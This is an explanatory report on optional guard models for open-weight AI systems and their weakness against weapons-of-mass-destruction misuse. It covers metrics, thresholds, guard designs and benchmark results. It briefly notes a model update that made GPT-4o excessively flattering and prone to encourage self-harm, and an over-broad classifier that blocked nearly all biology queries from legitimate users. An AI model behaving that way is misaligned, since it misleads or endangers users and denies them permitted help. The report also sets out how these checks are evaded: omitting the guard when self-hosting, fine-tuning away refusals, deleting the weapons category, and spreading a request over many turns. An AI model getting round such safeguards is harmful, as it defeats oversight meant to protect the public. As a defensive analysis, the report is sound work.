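# Optional safety classifiers for open-weight AI models and their value against weapons misuse

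## What a separate safety classifier is and why it is optional

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI all publish open-weight models. They also publish safety classifiers, or guard models, which are often much smaller and only label text as allowed or not allowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier, describes guard models as a common safety layer that evaluates prompts and answers against a policy, so that a deployment does not rely only on the main model's own behaviour.

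The guard is separate software. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its Llama models, lists Llama Guard 4 with its own download link, 12 billion parameters and input format. The main model runs well without it. The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs a model and decides which filters surround it, chooses whether to run the guard too, and has to supply the extra hardware and connecting code. The value of such an optional filter is an especially difficult question for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the possible harm is very large and the people of most concern have a reason to avoid the filter.

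### The path of a guarded prompt

Suppose a firm runs an open-weight model behind a chat window and uses a guard to check both questions and answers. When a user types a question, the firm's software first sends it to the guard, which acts as an input filter and returns a label or a score. For guards that return a score, the operator sets the threshold above which an item is flagged. If the question isn't flagged, the software forwards it to the main model, which writes an answer. The software then sends the question and answer together to the guard, which now acts as an output filter. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

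Checking a user's input and checking the main model's output are different tasks, even when one guard model does both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, separates them because users generally ask for information and AI systems generally provide it. In Meta's current format, the input check must leave out the main model's answer. The output check must include both sides of the exchange, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

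According to the Llama Guard 4 model card that NVIDIA hosts, an input filter catches unsafe content before the main model has produced anything, while an output filter lets the main model try to handle an unsafe question safely and censors the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. An input filter also misses harmful content that appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into hazardous production detail.

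Chat products usually display an answer while the main model is still writing it, so a guard that needs the complete output may flag a harmful passage only after the user has read it. The operator can hold back the whole answer until the check is done, which delays the response, or use a streaming guard, which scores the text piece by piece as it appears. But a streaming guard may cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless, or flag a harmful passage only when it is already on the screen.

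A guard's flag is only a signal, and the application decides how to act on it, as Lenin and colleagues explain. The application may stop the answer, replace the rest of it with safe text, or let it finish and send it for review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers likewise decide "how, if at all," to use the guard's conclusions. An operator can therefore run a guard, log every flag and still deliver every answer.

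### Refusal training and closed services

Unlike a guard model, refusal training makes the main model itself decline harmful requests. It changes the same parameters that produce the model's answers, so every downloaded copy carries it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to refuse a wide range of content by default. But OpenAI tells developers and enterprises that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections around the models it serves itself. Those protections, which include filters, do not come with the downloaded models.

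Refusals in the weights are not permanent either. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on new examples) to get past the refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. But fine-tuning takes some data, computing power and skill, while leaving out a guard takes none of these. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

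In a closed service, by contrast, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines, and every prompt passes through whatever filters the provider has installed. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system automatically handed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and deployed the new version in August, which in its own tests cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Because Anthropic ran the classifier itself, users could not decline the strict version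 and received the improved one without installing anything.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better guard, but it cannot install that guard on copies that other people run. It also cannot take those copies back, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI went back to the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after an April update made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

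Open-weight models do not always run unfiltered. In a hosted deployment, an operator runs the model, which may well be open-weight, and users reach it over a network. If the operator has put filters around the model, customers cannot remove them any more than users of Fable 5 can. Self-hosting means running the downloaded model on hardware one controls. The user is then also the operator, and decides whether to run a guard that might block their own requests. The hardware need not be unusual. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory, and the larger one fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

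### Measuring a guard's errors

Guards make mistakes. The Allen Institute for AI warns in *WildGuard* (2024), the paper on its own guard, that wrong judgments can let harmful requests or unsafe answers through. Evaluators count these mistakes by running the guard on items that people have already labelled and comparing its verdicts with the labels. The counts below are invented to illustrate a test with 1,000 prompts.

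| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Developers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is low whenever either one is low. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 71%.

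Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when harmful items are rare. The invented guard in the table is right 93.5% of the time, but a guard that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of harmful items flagged (80% for the guard in the table) and the share of legitimate items passed (95%). By this measure, the guard in the table scores 87.5%, and one that never flags anything scores 50%.

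All these figures depend on the threshold. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) lets users set thresholds on the guard's estimated probability of risk, and the guard in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) returns a continuous score for the same purpose. If the operator of the invented guard lowers the threshold so that it flags 90 harmful prompts and 135 legitimate ones, recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 15%. Precision drops to 40% and F1 to 55%, while balanced accuracy stays at 87.5%. Two reports on the same guard could therefore give quite different impressions if they use different metrics.

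AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a guard's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect guard has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, along with "optimal F1", the F1 score at the best available threshold. An operator who has to fix a threshold in advance may get a lower F1 score.

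Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test, which is one in ten in the table above. If the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, handled a million prompts of which 100 were harmful, it would still catch 80 of them, but it would also flag 49,995 legitimate prompts, and only about one flag in 626 would be correct. Requests about weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic than in any test set, so recall and the false positive rate are more useful to an operator than F1. For Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text, the model card on NVIDIA's site lists 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate. Both are averages over 13 equally weighted harm categories, and weapons of mass destruction fall under just one of them.

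### The main guard releases

Developers have been publishing guard models for three years. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025). The table lists the first release of each main series.

| Date | Guard model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | Meta |
| June 2024 | *WildGuard* | Allen Institute for AI |
| July 2024 | *ShieldGemma* | Google |
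| October 2024 | Granite Guardian | IBM |
| September 2025 | Qwen3Guard | Alibaba (Qwen team) |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Shieldstral | Mistral |

Meta's documentation now describes Llama Guard 4, which dates from April 2025. Smaller firms have since added their own guards. In October 2026, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) announced in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B was being added to a shared collection of safety models. Astroware AI published HaloGuard 2.0 in November.

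### What protection against weapons misuse requires

A weapons request is a request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many legitimate questions resemble such requests and share their vocabulary; Lenin and colleagues mention a historian who asks about chemical attacks in the First World War. Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model beyond what their other available means provide. A novice has no specialist training in the relevant science, while an expert has advanced training and practical laboratory experience in it. The distinction matters because the same answer can help a novice a great deal and an expert very little, or can be useless to a novice who lacks the skill to act on it.

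A guard model reduces the danger from weapons requests only under three conditions:

- The guard must be running, and the operator must act on its flags. In a hosted deployment this depends on the operator, and in self-hosting on the would-be misuser.
- It must recognise the request. That depends on the harm categories or written rules it applies, on its recall for weapons requests in particular, and on whether the operator can live with the false positives at the chosen threshold.
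- The blocked user must have no easy substitute, such as the same model on another host, a downloaded copy without a filter, a different model of similar ability, or the published literature.

Failure on any one of these undoes success on the other two. A guard with perfect recall on one hosted service does not stop someone who can download the same main model and run it at home.

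## How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model is usually a language model retrained to judge text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add to 1. To write an answer, an ordinary model picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A guard does the same, but its training has made a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" the likely next token.

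Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and HaloGuard all work this way, but they get their rules from different places. Llama Guard applies a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories that it learned in training and also receives in every prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are policy-conditioned guards, meaning they apply a written rule that the operator supplies at run time. HaloGuard learned its rules from training data and receives only the text to judge.

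### Llama Guard

For each check, the operator's software fills in a template. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints the Llama Guard 4 template in full. It has four parts: a task line that names whose messages to check, the list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and instructions for the form of the answer. The guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as S9 for "Indiscriminate Weapons".

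The first token the guard writes determines its verdict, so that token's probability can also serve as a score. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for the previous generation, explains that the developers use this probability as the "unsafe" score and then apply a threshold. An operator who reads only the written verdict gets whichever one was more likely.

Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on a small dataset of labelled prompt-answer pairs, 13,997 in all including those kept for testing. They took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected, had a Llama model write a mix of compliant and refusing answers, and asked Meta's red team (staff who test systems by attacking them) to label each prompt and each answer. Only 166 of the prompts fell under guns and illegal weapons, a category that then included biological and chemical weapons. A quarter of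 the data went to testing, which left roughly 125 weapons prompts and their answers to add to what the underlying Llama 2 model had already learned. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). For Llama Guard 3, Meta added human-written and synthetic data, including harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false positives.

An operator can delete some of the categories because they are listed in the prompt. Inan and colleagues altered their training examples to prepare the guard for this. In some, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the guard to ignore any harm missing from the list. *huggingface/transformers v4.51.3-LlamaGuard-preview*, Hugging Face's release notes for a widely used software library,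 includes sample code that excludes categories from Llama Guard 4 with a single setting. The example excludes three categories, including S9, which covers weapons of mass destruction. A firm can therefore run Llama Guard on every message without checking for these weapons.

An operator can also leave just one category in the prompt. The first token's probability then becomes a score for that category alone, so the operator can, for example, set a lower threshold for weapons than for defamation. Each category scored this way requires a separate check.

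Adding new rules is harder than deleting old ones. Meta's documentation invites operators to rewrite the category descriptions, and Inan and colleagues reported success with unfamiliar policies. But in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) got poor results when they asked a Llama Guard model to apply the moderation rules of the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, it reached an F1 score of 0.14, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from reached 0.44. Supplying the complete policy did not close the gap. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the exact scores are uncertain, and social media posts differ from chatbot conversations. Still, the result suggests that training on a fixed taxonomy can make a model worse at following other rules. Llama Guard may therefore not apply an operator's unusual weapons policy correctly,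 even though the template allows the operator to include it.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for operators who want to write their own rules. According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier isn't given the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. Any change to the policy therefore requires retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the policy along with the text to judge, so a change takes effect with the next request.

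Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, documentation from a company that hosts the model, gives an example of a complete check. The policy goes in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the text to judge goes in the user message. The policy contains instructions, definitions, a list of violations, a list of permitted content and four worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then its verdict, which in this example is a 1 for a violation, a category name and a one-sentence rationale. Operators can ask for other formats. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, which documents a software wrapper for the model, describes an added instruction that makes every reply end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" so that a program can read the verdict.

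*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of online notes on using the model, puts the best length for a policy at 400 to 600 tokens, although policies of about 10,000 tokens can still give reasonable results. Operators can also use existing policies, such as the set on teen safety that OpenAI released in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A weapons policy is harder to write well, because the author has to know which technical details are dangerous and describe them clearly enough for the model to recognise them, without turning the policy into a guide.

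The method comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, having the model label texts under various policies and rewarding it when its judgment matched that of human experts. The reward did not depend on how the reasoning was worded. An operator can read the reasoning to see why the guard flagged a text, which helps in revising a policy. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the operator's policy. According to the same paper, OpenAI used no additional biological data to turn the gpt-oss models into guards, so for biological weapons the guard has to apply the operator's policy using the biological knowledge gpt-oss already had.

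In OpenAI's main test, the guard applied several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the guard's labels were right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The scores are low partly because the test is so strict. If it had used ten policies, a guard that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would have got all ten right for only about 46% of texts. An operator can therefore infer little from the score about the error rate on a single weapons policy. The extra training did raise gpt-oss-120b's score by about 14 percentage points, putting it slightly ahead of GPT-5.

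OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Weapons requests are arguably such a risk. The other limitation OpenAI names is that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content that concerns biology, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power in some of the company's 2025 launches. An operator who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets a counterpart to Safety Reasoner but has to find or build the fast classifier separately.

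### Shieldstral

Shieldstral also applies the operator's rule, but it answers without reasoning first. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, the technical report on Mistral's guard, reduce every moderation task to a yes-or-no question. The input has a fixed system message and three fields that the operator fills in:

- an instruction, which sets the context and how strict to be;
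- a query, such as "Does this content promote violence?";
- a document, which is the prompt, the answer, or both together.

The model processes this input once and computes logits for the next token. The software ignores all of them except those for "yes" and "no". If y is the logit for "yes" and n the logit for "no", the score is

score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose y is 2.0 and n is 0.5. Then exp(y) is about 7.39, exp(n) is about 1.65, and the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. Equal logits give a score of 0.5. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

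The software can also start from probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 54%, "no" 12% and all other tokens together 34%, the score is 54 / (54 + 12), which is again 0.82. The code in *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's model card for the guard, does this calculation. The default threshold is 0.5. The score measures how probable "yes" is relative to "no" for this question and this wording, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of such texts are harmful.

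Calvi and colleagues trained the guard on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million text samples from open-source datasets, 4.4 million synthetic text samples and 4.5 million with images. The number of distinct texts is smaller, because one text can appear with many questions. A violent message might appear once with a question about violence, where the correct answer is "yes", and again with a question about another harm, where it is "no". The developers also added reworded copies of "yes" samples to balance the two answers. The total is therefore hard to compare with Llama Guard's 13,997 labelled pairs.

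The synthetic samples train the guard to distinguish between similar categories of harm. Another language model rewrites a harmless text so that it falls into one harmful category but not a closely related one, and writes a question about each category. The guard must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other about the same text, so it can't succeed by recognising harmful language in general. During training, the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard assigned to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 2.3 for 10%.

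An experiment with partly trained versions shows the effect of each kind of data on categories that the developers had designed separately from the training categories. Without safety training, the underlying 3-billion-parameter model never answered "yes", so its recall was zero. Training on public data raised recall to 46%, with 91% precision, so the model still missed more than half of the violations under these unfamiliar rules. Adding the synthetic samples raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. The developers then averaged the weights of the two trained versions with a small share of a general instruction-following model, which gave 86% recall and 92% precision.

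The model card advises one policy per query, so an operator who wants separate scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has to run four checks. A broad question ("Is this content unsafe?"), with the categories listed in the instruction field, needs only one check, but the score does not show which category caused it.

### Moving the threshold

The six prompts below have invented scores. Three are weapons requests and three are legitimate questions.

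| Prompt | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request A | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons request B | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Historian's question about chemical attacks | 0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons request C | 0.42 | No | Yes |
| Hospital planner's question about decontamination | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Traveller's question about a train timetable | 0.03 | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags two of the three weapons requests and one of the three legitimate questions, so recall is 67% and the false positive rate is 33%. At 0.3, it flags all three weapons requests and a second legitimate question, the hospital planner's, so recall rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 67%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither rate can fall.

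A threshold of 0.6 would still be better than 0.5, because the historian's question would pass and recall would remain at 67%. But no threshold can both catch request C and pass the historian's question, because the historian's question has the higher score. The guard would have to score request C higher than the historian's question, which would take better training or a better-written rule.

### HaloGuard

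Astroware AI built the training data for its guard around pairs like request C and the historian's question. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to block and what to allow in each area. The idea comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses only in its own services. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 parts, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of the 46 parts, 29 cover harmful areas, including chemical, biological, and radiological and nuclear weapons, and 17 cover ordinary harmless topics.

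Language models then wrote training prompts for the subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* specifies a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The counterpart for arson, for example, might be a fire investigator's question about accelerants. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include treaties, laboratory safety, decontamination and history. If words such as "nerve agent" appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, the guard cannot classify them well by the words alone. Of the 1,259,451 records in the release, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are plainly harmless.

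Generated data can also introduce bias. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts as well reduced the problem, but the smaller model still flagged about two-thirds of safe prompts in the Indian and Southeast Asian languages tested.

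At run time, the guard receives only the user's prompt and outputs one of 75 short labels, each combining a verdict with a category. Its confidence comes from the probability of that label. The developers set a separate threshold for each label using data held back from training, so they can favour recall for high-risk categories and avoid false positives for topics with many legitimate uses. An operator can tighten or loosen these thresholds, but a new rule requires new data and new training. Training on the existing data took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger one on two H100 GPUs.

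HaloGuard 1.0 is an input filter only, so an operator who relies on it needs another guard for the output.

### Size, memory and delay

A guard's parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 12 billion parameters of Llama Guard 4 occupy about 24 GB before the guard processes any text. The table's figures for Llama Guard and HaloGuard come from this calculation and cover only the weights.

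| Guard | Parameters | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | About 24 GB | Verdict, then category codes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117 billion | One H100 GPU (80 GB) | Reasoning, then verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | 16 GB | Reasoning, then verdict |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 16 GB | One token |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 or 4 billion | About 1.6 or 8 GB | Short label |

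Developers have several ways to reduce the computing resources that a guard model needs. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model in which each of the main layers contains one shared block and sixteen specialised blocks. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, Meta removed all the specialised blocks, kept the shared ones and trained what remained as a classifier. For Llama Guard 3, Meta also published a version that stores its numbers at lower precision and is about 40% smaller. In Meta's tests on English prompts, this version's recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.3% for the full version.

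The gpt-oss-safeguard models have specialised blocks but use only a few of them for each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion, according to the larger model's page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. This saves computation, but the operator must still keep all the parameters in memory. TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits on a GPU with 16 GB. A firm that runs gpt-oss-120b on one 80 GB GPU would need a second GPU to add the larger guard, and could spend far less by choosing Shieldstral or HaloGuard.

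Delay depends mostly on how many tokens the guard generates. A language model can read its whole input and produce the first token in one pass, but it needs another pass for each token after that. Shieldstral stops after one token. Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token and needs only a few more for the category codes. gpt-oss-safeguard may generate a long passage of reasoning first, which Calvi and colleagues say makes it considerably less efficient. Operators can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how long users can wait.

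A long policy doesn't necessarily slow a guard model down much. Majumdar and colleagues measured how fast Gemma 4, a general-purpose open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, moderated Bluesky posts. It handled about 61 posts a minute with a 242-word policy and about 49, roughly a fifth fewer, with the complete policy of roughly 3,000 words.

The guards also differ in how much text they can take in. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, including the category list. HaloGuard's training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long. Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that range, although the design could in theory accept 256,000. According to the model card, very long documents can make the guard less reliable even within the recommended range.

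### Requests spread over several turns

A person can spread a request for help with a weapon over a long conversation. Each question may be one that a chemistry student could reasonably ask, and each answer may be harmless by itself. A guard that receives only one exchange at a time might correctly score every exchange at 0.1 and still miss the larger request. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because many innocent questions would have the same score.

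HaloGuard 1.0 is exposed to this problem because it judges a single prompt, and its developers list gradually revealed intent among the cases that need other safeguards. Llama Guard's template can include earlier turns, but only as context for a verdict on the last message. Inan and colleagues kept only the first prompt of each conversation in the original training data, so the guard had little training in using that context. gpt-oss-safeguard can classify whole chats, and Shieldstral judges whatever text the operator puts in the document field. With these two, the operator's software determines how much of the conversation the guard receives.

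Checking the whole conversation at every turn takes a lot of compute. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the guard processes 10,000 tokens at the twentieth turn and 105,000 over all twenty turns, compared with a total of 10,000 if it checked only the new text. By the third turn, the conversation would be 1,500 tokens long, too long for a guard limited to 1,200.

For long inputs, *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes a sliding window. The software cuts the text into overlapping pieces, the guard judges each piece separately, and one unsafe piece is enough to flag the whole text. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four checks. The developers intend this mainly for review after the fact, because the extra checks would slow down a live conversation. Checking several pieces also produces more false positives. If a guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless pieces,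 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 19% of harmless four-piece texts. Because the guard never sees all the pieces together, it can also miss a request that is recognisable only from distant parts of the conversation combined.

None of these four guards stores anything between checks, so none can connect separate conversations on its own. Only an operator who keeps records by user and has some way of reviewing them could notice a pattern that develops over several days.

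## What guard categories and standard tests cover

Published guard models differ in whether their rules mention weapons of mass destruction. Two model cards, the Llama Guard 4 card on NVIDIA's site and Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, include full category lists. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the prompts for most other guards, among them NVIDIA's own Nemotron Safety Guard.

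| Guard | Wording that covers weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | "Indiscriminate Weapons" (S9): creating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosive weapons | Named, in one shared category |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | "chemical_weapons", "biological_weapons", "radiological_nuclear" | Named, in separate categories |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | "Guns and Illegal Weapons" (S4) | Not named; left to general weapons, violence or crime categories |
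| WildGuard | Asks only whether a request is harmful | Not named; left to harm in general |
| ShieldGemma | A guideline that the operator can supply | Up to the operator |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | A criterion that the operator writes | Up to the operator |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy that the operator writes | Up to the operator |
| Shieldstral | A yes-no question that the operator writes | Up to the operator |

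Meta based Llama Guard's list on the safety taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. As worded, S9 covers only creating these weapons, so a question about using one would have to fall under S1, violent crimes, which includes terrorism. S9 also covers more than weapons of mass destruction. In the model card's example, the guard classifies a one-line question about making a bomb as S9, so a count of S9 flags in a log will include ordinary bomb questions.

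HaloGuard's three weapons categories would let an operator see which kind of weapon a flag concerns. Its published template gives the guard a short policy and a list of 29 harmful categories along with the user's prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes separate thresholds, but the released 0.8-billion-parameter model uses a threshold of 0.65 for every category, according to Astroware's model card.

Nemotron Safety Guard has 23 categories, and none mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A request for a biological weapon would have to fall under "Guns and Illegal Weapons", "Violence", "Criminal Planning/Confessions" or the catch-all "Other". NVIDIA's smaller reasoning guard uses the same list without "Other". WildGuard's prompt lists no categories, so its verdict depends on what it learned about harm from its training examples. These guards may still flag weapons requests,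 but an operator can't tell from the wording how they will treat them. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested several guards on biological tasks, and only one of them, Llama Guard 4, had a taxonomy that named biological weapons.

Some guards let operators write their own policy, which can be as specific as they like, but a general-purpose policy may be no more specific than Nemotron's list. Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, has one line on weapons, covering the "creation, acquisition, or use" of weapons or explosives. It names no chemical or biological agents.

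Qwen3Guard has a fixed list of categories and a third verdict, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The operator has to decide whether to block texts labeled "controversial".

### Topic and uplift

A category such as "biological weapons" names a topic, but an answer's topic doesn't determine whether it would help someone build a weapon.

Suppose one user asks why countries stopped vaccinating children against smallpox. Another describes a laboratory procedure without naming the organism, says that one step keeps failing and asks what to change. The first question mentions a feared disease, but the answer is in any encyclopedia and wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The second mentions no disease or weapon and almost certainly comes from a student or technician, but someone trying to make a weapon without laboratory experience would need the same kind of help. A guard that has learned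 to react to feared diseases would flag the first question and pass the second.

No guard can measure uplift directly, because the text rarely shows what the user already knows or could find elsewhere. A guard can judge how specific and usable the requested help is, and any purpose the user states. Astroware tries to capture this in its policy, which classes sensitive discussions as safe if they offer "no actionable real-world uplift for harm".

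The same card gives two sample prompts about one toxic gas. In the first, the user wants to make the gas at home to hurt people at the office, and the guard assigns an unsafe probability of 0.99. In the second, the user asks, for a history class, what international inspectors found about the gas's use in Syria, and the guard assigns 0.02. The guard is clearly not just matching the name of the gas. But the pair is easy to tell apart because the first user states an intent to hurt people, while the laboratory question above gives no such clue.

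*HaloGuard 1.0* explains that a list of categories cannot settle such cases because each category contains both harmful and legitimate uses, and the list does not specify the boundary between them. Its developers wrote the harmless counterparts for training from nine fixed angles, including law, history, journalism, clinical work and detection. They also put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a "critical" tier, which permits only a narrow range of questions. This is reasonable given the possible harm, but it means more false positives for people who work in these fields.

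An output filter has more information, because the answer shows how much detail the main model supplied. But the guard may not use that information. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe answer and one unsafe answer. The guard classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, while random guessing would do so in 25%. The early version did worse because it was mostly judging the prompt, so it tended to give both answers the same verdict.

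The cause was the training data. Of 144,721 unsafe answers, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually predict the label without using the rest of the answer. The developers first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They then wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt that differed only in whether they provided uplift. In one early attempt, accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but the average F1 score on six standard tests rose by only 0.16 points. Different language models had written the safe and unsafe answers, and the developers suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise those models' writing styles.

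For the final corrective data, the same language model wrote both answers in each pair. About half of the unsafe answers began with harmless text and became harmful later. After this second round of training, the average F1 score rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

The early version had an F1 score of 72.8%, higher than the 68.9% that Lenin and colleagues list for Llama Guard 4 on the same six tests. A guard can evidently score respectably on standard tests while barely distinguishing harmful from harmless answers to the same question.

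### A large comparison without a weapons category

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe prompts. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed about 75% of them, and Llama Guard 4 missed about 67%. Across the guards tested, size had no clear relationship with recall.

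The table shows seven of the guards. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and the test kept 103 of them. RealToxicityPrompts contains naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. The false positive rates follow from the published recall and precision figures.

| Guard | Recall, all prompts | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
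| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 100% | 80% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 99% | 73% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 99% | 62% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 82% | 38% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 92% | 22% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 81% | 20% | 7% |

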